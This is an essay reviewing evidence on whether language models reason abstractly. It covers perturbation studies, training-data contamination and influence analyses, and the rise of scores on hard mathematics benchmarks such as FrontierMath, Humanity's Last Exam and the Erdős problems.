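The other 12 models may still have had small drops in performance, since 100 templates are too few to detect them. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so we can't conclude much about larger models from the reanalysis. Still, the reanalysis makes the original study poor evidence that language models in general can't reason.

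### A sentence that doesn't matter

Accuracy fell much further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that has no effect on the answer, in a test that Długosz and colleagues did not repeat. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small model Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra sentence, helped some weaker models, but several other models did not improve.

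These drops are too large to be due to chance, but the way people read word problems might explain some of them. School problems rarely include a detail without a reason, so people expect details to matter. The researchers didn't give these questions to pupils, so we don't know how many would also have subtracted the small kiwis. Other mistakes are harder to explain this way. When a problem gave current prices, asked what Liam should pay now and added that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off.

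### Alice's brother

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) presents a puzzle that gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Neither number in the puzzle is ever larger than 7, and there are no distracting sentences.

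The researchers gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in these numbers, with 60 attempts at each. Its accuracy was close to zero on one version and close to 100% on another. This happened with three styles of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully.

Three controls kept the puzzle's first sentence and changed the question. The new questions were how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question and, like the original, requires remembering that Alice is a girl. Models solved the controls reliably for all the numbers used, so they could do the arithmetic and follow the family relations.

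The swings between versions are more informative than a low average would be. A model that always forgot to count Alice would fail every version, so something about the particular numbers was affecting the result. A wrong method may sometimes give the right answer. For example, a model that repeated the number of brothers would be right whenever Alice has one more brother than sisters. Four sets of numbers are too few to rule out every coincidence like this, though similar swings appeared in related puzzles, some with six sets. Whether or not coincidence explains the swings, a model that shows them isn't reliably using the rule "sisters plus one".

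Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of some puzzles.

### Scrambled letters

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed almost everything about how the problems looked, rather than just a few numbers. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which students see phrases from an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the rules and then translate something new. Students don't need to know the language, but a model may already know some of it. GPT-4o correctly translated a sentence into Welsh even when the researchers had removed the information needed to work it out.

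To make such knowledge useless, they swapped the letters of each language. They couldn't do this at random, because some rules depend on how letters are related. The Turkish suffix meaning "without", for example, is *-siz* after a syllable with *e* or *i* and *-suz* after one with *o* or *u*. If the swap separated *e* from *i*, the pattern would disappear. So experts wrote rules for each problem that kept such groups together, and two medallists from the international contest checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solution.

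The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the scrambled ones. Losses were generally larger for widely spoken languages, and scores on a Japanese and a Finnish problem fell by 59 points. Models also did worse on scrambled versions of five problems from 2025 that the organisers had not yet published, so memorised answers can't fully explain the drop. Much of the advantage on the originals probably came from knowing something about the languages.

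A Welsh-speaking student would have the same advantage, and we wouldn't conclude that the student can't reason. Scores on the original questions overstated how well models infer rules from examples, but scores on the scrambled versions are still well above zero, and the scrambled text could hardly have been in the training data. Results also vary between scrambled versions of the same question. GPT-5's score drops from 48% to 29% if we count only its worst result on each question.

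Unusually, this study also measured how scrambling the spelling affects people. The researchers randomly gave each of 172 people an original or scrambled version of one of six fairly easy problems. People's performance fell by 5.7% on the scrambled versions. On the same six problems, the models' performance fell by 8.6% on average, but that of reasoning models fell by only 5.8%, about the same as people's. There is no such comparison for the harder problems, so a drop in the models' performance there could mean either that they rely on familiar languages or that scrambled text is harder to work with.

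### Scrambled names in Lean

A mathematical version of the same idea is to remove the names from formal proofs. The Natural Number Game teaches the proof language Lean by having players build arithmetic from a few axioms. For instance, they prove that 0 + *n* = *n*, which they can then use in later proofs. An experienced reader knows what to expect from names such as "add" and "succ" (for successor, the next number).

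*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) replaced the names of definitions, axioms and theorems with increasingly random strings. The prompt supplied everything the model was allowed to use, and Lean checked the proofs. Five models each attempted 68 theorems five times at each of six levels of scrambling.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change. All five took longer. Li attributes the delay to reconstructing an unfamiliar theory. Random strings may also break into more tokens, which would slow a model down even if the reasoning were no harder.

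The test used only 68 theorems, so it could have missed a small drop in performance. The theory behind the names was still ordinary arithmetic, and a model might have recognised it, though none of the three mentioned doing so. That would have meant matching the new theory to a known one by logical structure alone, which is close to what most people mean by abstract reasoning. Whether or not they recognised it, these three models did not need the familiar names to prove the theorems.

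### Competition problems as stories

We can also keep the mathematics of a problem and put it in a story. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents two such versions of problems from several sources, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a difficult American school contest. The first version sets each problem in a realistic situation. The second also hides some of the given facts behind small calculations. For example, instead of mentioning 25 indicator lights, it might say that the lights form exactly 300 pairs.

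| Model and contest | Original | Story | Story with hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |

Each contest has 30 problems, so GPT-5's fall from 90% to 83.3% is a difference of two problems. Scores moved in much the same direction across the 61 models in the study, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The version with hidden facts adds steps, so we would expect any solver who occasionally makes mistakes to do somewhat worse on it.

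Ambiguity is a more serious worry, as an example from Cao and colleagues shows. The original problem is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, each at most 3⁶ = 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷, and to give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. There are 885,735 triples, so the answer is 735. In the story with hidden facts, the numbers become the steps taken by three drones, which must be "below" a threshold that the solver works out to be 729. Read literally, this excludes 729 itself, which lowers the count to 873,422 and changes the answer to 422. A model that followed the story exactly would therefore be marked wrong. Three experts reviewed the rewritten problems, and one slip doesn't mean that such errors are common, but even a few would account for a noticeable part of a gap of two or three problems.

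Cao and colleagues found that most errors came from setting up the wrong mathematical problem. GPT-5 set up the right one 81.4% of the time on average. To find the mathematics in a story, a model has to decide which details to ignore, so these failures are more relevant to abstraction than a slip in a long multiplication. Training on similar stories reduced the gap but did not close it.

### Writing the formula, then using it

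A model that has grasped the structure of a problem should be able to state that structure in general terms. Barman and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 214 school problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers labelled the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and asked the model for a formula for her daily income, which is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. They then told it to use its formula on a matching problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × $17 = $3,485.

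When asked only for the answer to the second problem, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 91.6% right, and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When the models had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72%. So the two models differed a good deal in how well they could state a general rule and follow it, which an ordinary test would not have revealed.

With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B's score when using its formulas fell to 43.5%. Of the 191 correct formulas it had written, it applied 181 correctly to the ordinary numbers but only 90 to the large ones. These extra failures were errors in calculation, and a person without a calculator would also make more of them with larger numbers.

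In another experiment, the researchers gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90, so it must have found most of the sums another way. Correct answers therefore couldn't show whether it had followed the procedure, though its own method wasn't necessarily less general.

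Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to use abstraction. That conclusion is fair for the open models they report on, such as Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, although Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 89% of the problems. The test also supplied the variables, so the models did not have to decide which details to turn into variables.

### Right sixteen times in a row

Most of these gaps are smaller in stronger models. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two more conditions to their school problems, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88%, while o1-preview's stayed roughly level at 94%. But the mathematical studies above tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

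For the models of late 2026, the best evidence comes from a test of easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. The same five models passed an average of 86% of the groups.

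Some of the difference is just arithmetic. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, passed 92.4% of the groups. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its results on a question rarely varied between tries.

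Among the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors on only one of the four versions of a question, whereas we would expect a model that lacked an ability to fail all four. This fits the pattern-matching view, which predicts sensitivity to surface details, but two other findings count against that explanation. The original questions were about as hard as their variants, and different models tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the other three versions caused few errors. Perhaps that variant was harder in some way that its writers hadn't noticed.

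An AI judge classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to misreading an image, such as miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the version it was given, or had accepted a false premise. These errors are the clearest cases of wrongly matching a question to something seen before. On questions about mathematics and following procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of the groups.

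People took an easier version of the test. Each person answered only the original question from a group, once, and the researchers then discarded the group if more than one of four people got that question wrong. People got 90.8% of the remaining questions right. Nobody measured how often a person could get all 16 answers right, so the models' 86% doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. People and models also had trouble with different kinds of questions. Before the researchers discarded any questions, people were most accurate on images and least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

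The scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%.

### Looking for the questions in the training data

Perturbation tests give only indirect evidence of what a model has seen. A more direct check is to search the training data for contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them. Few outsiders can search that data, and those who look only for exact strings of words can miss reworded copies, which can also raise a model's score.

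Researchers can compare models' scores on old and new questions. Fodor's sceptical review *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 got 65% of public physics questions right but only 26% of freshly generated ones. It also cites an estimate that exposure to similar tasks had raised GPT-3 models' scores on older tests by about 20 points. Both results could overstate the effect of exposure if the newer questions were harder, and both concern models that are now several generations old.

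Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the puzzle about Alice, and it went from failing the puzzle to doing well on all four versions. Because such exposure can easily hide a weakness, we can't tell by changing the numbers whether a model worked the puzzle out or learned it from practice problems with the same template.

Exposure can also teach a general method, so it matters what kind of document a model learned from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this with access to the training data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Instead, they estimated how the model would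 change if training gave the document slightly more weight:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its error in predicting document x, and f(θ) is the log-probability it gives to the answer being studied. The last factor describes how training on the document pushes the parameters. H measures how the total training error curves around the current parameters, so its inverse makes the estimated change smaller in directions where that error would rise steeply. The first factor converts the change in parameters into a change in the answer's log-probability. In a smaller experiment, removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so the estimates do identify documents that affect accuracy.

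Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two language models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved simple equations, the slope of a line through two points, or arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. If the models had been retrieving stored answers, documents containing those answers should have ranked near the top. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

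Missing answers don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found results of individual steps in documents ranked outside the top 500. The highly ranked documents often explained a method. For questions about slopes, they included a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice exercise that both gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents with such a procedure were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

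A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For factual questions, a document's influence on one usually had little relation to its influence on another. The researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation in influence between them, so similar wording can't explain much of the correlation between the mathematical questions.

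The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed rarer documents that contained the exact answers and mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

Their results count against the idea that models look up answers to similar questions, at least for simple mathematics. But a model that has learned the slope formula from textbooks and code still depends on its training data for the method, and every question could be solved with methods that the training documents explained.

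## Low scores on hard mathematics benchmarks and how long they lasted

Questions about slopes are easy, and countless documents explain the method. Researchers who wanted to know whether models could go further wrote much harder problems, in most cases keeping them off the internet. The first scores, from late 2024 to mid-2025, were very low, and some people took them to mean that models couldn't reason or would need many years to catch up. The scores then rose quickly:

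| Test | Early scores | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 50%, GPT-5.4 Pro (spring 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 25% for one model, under 5% for the rest (spring 2025) | full marks on a harder contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2026) |

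The conditions changed between the early and later results. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, for example, and Epoch AI corrected many of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026.

### FrontierMath

The best models scored about 5% on MATH, a set of school contest problems, when it appeared in 2021, and more than 90% by 2024 (Skuse, *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*). Because models had outgrown the older tests, Epoch AI worked with over 60 mathematicians on about 300 new problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes three tiers of these problems. The first is about as hard as an olympiad or a difficult undergraduate course, the second suits advanced graduate students, and the third resembles the exploratory questions people meet early in a PhD.

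Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a large whole number or a complicated expression, so a model is very unlikely to guess it and a program can grade it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the current procedure. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right, regardless of its reasoning. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems now in the full set and tests models on the rest. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

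The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* reported that when FrontierMath launched in November 2024, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 2% of its problems, although they had scored above 90% on earlier mathematics tests. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* later wrote that this result showed the models "lacked the ability to reason". Among the mathematicians Epoch consulted, Terence Tao expected the benchmark's third tier to resist AI for several years. According to AI World, Igor Pak of UCLA thought that AI would solve some problems within five or ten years but might not solve others for 50.

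OpenAI's o4-mini was solving around 20% of the problems by April 2025. The best single run reached 29% by October, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in spring 2026.

Errors in the benchmark probably made the early scores understate what models could do, because a correct solution would have scored zero if the answer key was wrong. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. After OpenAI found more than expected while testing its models, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. The revised version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. But the errors can't explain a score below 2%, because the audit left more than half of the problems unchanged.

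### Tier 4

In 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. The authors signed non-disclosure agreements and discussed the problems only on Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. They earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini failed, and 30 mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley looking for the last problems and found ten. A low first score for o4-mini was therefore partly a result of how the authors chose the problems.

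The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Together, the models had solved three problems, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

The low scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. After an audit corrected 12 problems and removed seven, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, rounded up from 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

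Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, had seen earlier models look for numerical shortcuts. According to henry, he said that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The scoring ignores the method, so a model can earn the point with a formula guessed from small cases, like the one Deep Think used on a practice problem. Pantone's remark rules out such a guess on his problem, but the scores can't show whether the model guessed on the other 40.

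### Humanity's Last Exam and olympiad proofs

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand experts. It covers many academic subjects, of which mathematics is the largest. The questions have short or multiple-choice answers, and a language model grades each response against the correct answer. Leading models had to fail a question before human reviewers looked at it, so even the best of those models would have scored poorly on almost any set of questions chosen this way. The organisers published most of the questions but kept a private set, which would reveal a model that had merely learned the public ones.

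Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. They concluded that models were far below human experts on closed academic questions, but thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike the early models, it had tools, so part of the gain comes from looking things up and running code.

All these tests score only final answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for complete proofs of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They ran the models within hours of the contest, so the problems did not need to be kept secret. Expert judges gave each proof up to 7 points, as in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%, although several of the models did very well on contests that score only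 final answers. The models often spotted a pattern in small cases and treated it as proved. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning.

That was a fair description of the models they tested, but it was soon out of date. Within four months, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI had written full proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had 30 experts grade anonymous solutions to ten problems from current research, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra got seven right for a total of $36, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on it, got nine.

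### How much was within reach in October 2025?

A model may solve different problems each time it takes the same test. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham estimated how many problems in the benchmark's first three tiers the models of the time could solve in repeated tries. He ran GPT-5 32 times and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. As k doubled from 1 to 32, the share rose from 29% to 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46%. Later doublings added less, so he expected the share to level off below 50%. He also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

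Burnham then pooled every run Epoch had, from several companies' models. Together, the models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. He allowed 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and about 6 for further runs of the others, which brought the limit to 70%. The models mostly solved the same problems, but ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had. It was the only one that could search the web, so some of those 14 may have depended on obscure knowledge.

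The estimate was about the models of October 2025, so later scores can't refute it. But they do bear on Burnham's question at the time of whether future gains would come from problems that no model had ever solved. Such gains would be a meaningful advance in capability, while gains on problems that some model had already solved would show only better reliability.

The Tier 4 results give a fairly clear answer, though Burnham's runs did not include that tier. Models had solved three of its problems at the launch, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. Even if all 12 corrected problems had previously been impossible to get right, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 25 unchanged problems that no model had solved in July 2025. Greater reliability on problems that models had already solved can't explain those results.

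The same article cited Epoch's projection that a single model would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The best score Skuse reported in the spring was 50%, so progress was then behind the forecast.

### Litt's view in January 2026

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had a different reason to doubt that rising scores meant much. In an interview with Epoch AI, he argued that benchmarks mainly measure knowledge when language models take them. This fits Epoch's finding that creativity ratings made little difference to Deep Think's scores. A person would have to suspect an obscure intermediate result and then prove it, but a model may already have learned it from the literature, so the question can test the model's memory instead of its reasoning.

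Litt also found the models' ability very uneven. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, where it helps to write code and training examples are plentiful. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and went one or two steps beyond it. He thought models would remain uneven if they kept developing in the same way, much as mathematicians are good at different things. He also thought they had not yet succeeded where creativity was required.

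He was right that models would soon saturate benchmarks limited to what a person can do in a few hours. Tier 4, where a problem could take its author weeks to prepare, lasted only eight months longer. The differences between fields now look smaller than he described. First Proof's problems ranged from geometry and topology to statistics, and at least one system solved each of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that the open problems in a large OpenAI release of October 2026 came from most broad areas of mathematics. But success still varies widely from one problem to another, as the results on unsolved problems show.

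Litt's forecasts about research held up less well. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts, and he gave odds of 3 to 1. In the January interview he still put Besiroglu's chance of winning at around 25%, perhaps a little higher. A month later he said he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August.

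Litt also gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, within ten years. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it ten months later. Litt had predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in those ten years. Whether the proof contradicts that prediction depends on how much Alpöge contributed.

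### Problems with no known solution

Companies tend to announce the open problems their models solve and say little about the failures. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), that most of this evidence had not come from controlled tests. Testing models on a fixed list of unsolved problems at least shows how many they fail to solve.

In January 2026, Epoch AI launched Open Problems, a new branch of *FrontierMath*, with 14 questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. It grew to 50 questions in July. Because no one knows the answers, Epoch chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, where any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in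 moments, but it could never try every possible grid. When a solution has to work for infinitely many numbers, the model submits a general method, and Epoch's program tests it on difficult unsolved cases.

This design excludes most research mathematics, where the goal is a proof rather than an object. It also includes some impossible problems, because the object may not exist or may be too large to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable. Epoch doesn't give models a percentage score, because it retires each problem once someone has solved it and later solutions would not be new discoveries. Instead, it sorts the problems by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and records which ones have been solved.

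GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think made little progress in the first trials. They could generally solve easier variants with known answers, so they understood the questions. On the real problems, they sometimes tried to find an answer by optimisation when a new concept was probably necessary. At other times they identified the problem as open and stopped trying.

The first success came in March 2026, on a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the solution. Epoch later removed the problem because it decided the problem had not been notable enough. In August a commenter on Understanding AI counted three of the 50 problems as solved by AI, mostly among the less interesting ones. That month three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix together, and Epoch AI provisionally credited the solution to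 AI.

Also in August, a team working with AI solved the inverse Galois problem for a group called M23, which asks for a polynomial with a particular set of symmetries. Litt had said in January that a concerted effort would solve it. A member of the team said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. Epoch first credited the solution to people. In September it introduced a separate label for problems that people and AI had solved together, because it had seen several that people directing AI would probably not have solved without AI.

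### The Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures from the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting, all of them open in August 2026. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, a computer-checked language, and the model has to prove or disprove it in Lean. The model has no internet access but has a library of 476,000 older mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

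Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results in September. GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

The budget and the use of Lean both held the score down. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, each at a cost of more than $300. But the whole effort cost over $220,000, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing. Lean can also multiply the work, because a proof may depend on known theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before completing the Lean proof. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

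By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and at any cost, so it can't be compared with the 3%. But many of the 17 came from the release described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech and colleagues, an internal model produced 372 results in that release after attempting about 4,000 problems. Of those results, 63% were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted, so it was still much more likely to fail than succeed on any particular open problem.

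### Forecasts drawn from low scores

The mathematicians' forecasts for FrontierMath were much too cautious. Tao expected the third tier to last "several years", but the harder fourth tier lasted less than two, and none of its problems lasted close to the decades that Epoch's website had warned of. Forecasts about mathematics outside the benchmarks were also too cautious. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

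Epoch's projection of 70% did not err in that direction. The mathematicians relied on scores and on their judgment of how hard the problems would be for people, which is a poor guide to how long a problem will remain unsolved by a model trained on most of the literature.

A score near zero is weak evidence about future scores, as a rough calculation shows. Burnham suggested imagining a problem as a chain of steps, with the same chance of getting each one right. With ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model could improve from 30% to 60% per step with almost no change in its score, and further improvement would then raise the score sharply. Real steps differ in difficulty, and some problems may need an idea that the model never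 has. But in this simple case a score can go from nearly zero to nearly perfect without any new kind of reasoning, so we should be as careful about inferring abstract reasoning from a steep rise as about inferring its absence from a low score.

### Could training for the test explain the rise?

A sceptic can accept all the scores but object that companies have trained their models on similar problems. Hard questions with short, checkable answers are ideal for reinforcement learning, and developers can see from a famous benchmark what sort of question to train on. A high score might then mean that models had learned to solve FrontierMath problems without becoming much better at mathematics in general.

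The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, from the time of o3-mini, contrasted OpenAI's reported 32% on FrontierMath with models' failures on contest problems for 14- and 15-year-olds, where they seemed to go in circles. The author doubted that better prompting or more computing time would help much. That contrast is hard to maintain now that models get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

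OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath is another concern, but it can't explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on Tier 4. Practice on similar problems could, because any company can commission them. The best evidence that the improvement extends beyond short-answer questions is that models have also succeeded on First Proof and on Erdős conjectures. First Proof's referees read full written arguments on unpublished research problems, and the Erdős conjectures had no known solutions to train on.

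In September 2026, one model solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems but only two of 68 Erdős problems. Specialised training could explain the gap, but so could the greater difficulty of the Erdős problems, the $300 limit and the work of writing in Lean. The two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tests differ in all these respects.

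## What a low score can and cannot show

A model that fails a mathematics problem may lack a concept that the problem requires. It may also have run out of time, failed to recall the name of a theorem or received a question with a mistake in it. All of these failures score zero, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Seven explanations of failure

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would single it out |
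|---|---|---|
| Missing abstraction | Attempts get stuck at the same point, even with plenty of time and the relevant facts | Supply the concept but not the rest of the solution |
| Missing knowledge | The model misremembers theorems or makes them up, and does worse in obscure fields | Supply the theorems, or a way to search for them |
| Unreliable steps | Mistakes occur in different places, and success falls steadily with length | Change only the number of steps, or let the model check and redo each one |
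| Too little computing time | Attempts end at the limit, and scores rise with the budget | Raise only the limit |
| An awkward tool or format | The argument is right but the submitted answer is not | Grade the argument separately |
| Early giving up | The model writes less on harder problems, with budget to spare | Make it continue, or give it one part at a time |
| Faulty questions | Strong models and experts all fail the same question, or agree on a different answer | Have experts solve the question from scratch |

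*Lean Finder V2* (2026) compares tools for searching Mathlib, the main library of the proof language Lean, while keeping everything else fixed. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 attempts the same 100 algebra problems three times with each of four search tools and three times with none. The agent can spend at most $1 on each problem, and a full run of 100 problems costs between $90 and $98. Most attempts must therefore come close to the limit, so many of the failures may have happened only because the money ran out.

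The explanations can also overlap. On the chessboard with missing corners, a solver who hasn't thought of colours can still search through the domino positions, but the search quickly becomes enormous as the board grows. A failure on a large board will look like too little computing time, and extra time will help on slightly larger boards. It could also look like unreliable steps, because a longer search has more chances to go wrong. The most direct test is to tell the solver to colour the board. If that leads to a proof and other hints of similar length don't, the missing abstraction was probably the obstacle. OMEGA, a benchmark from 2025, instead changes problems so that a familiar method no longer solves them.

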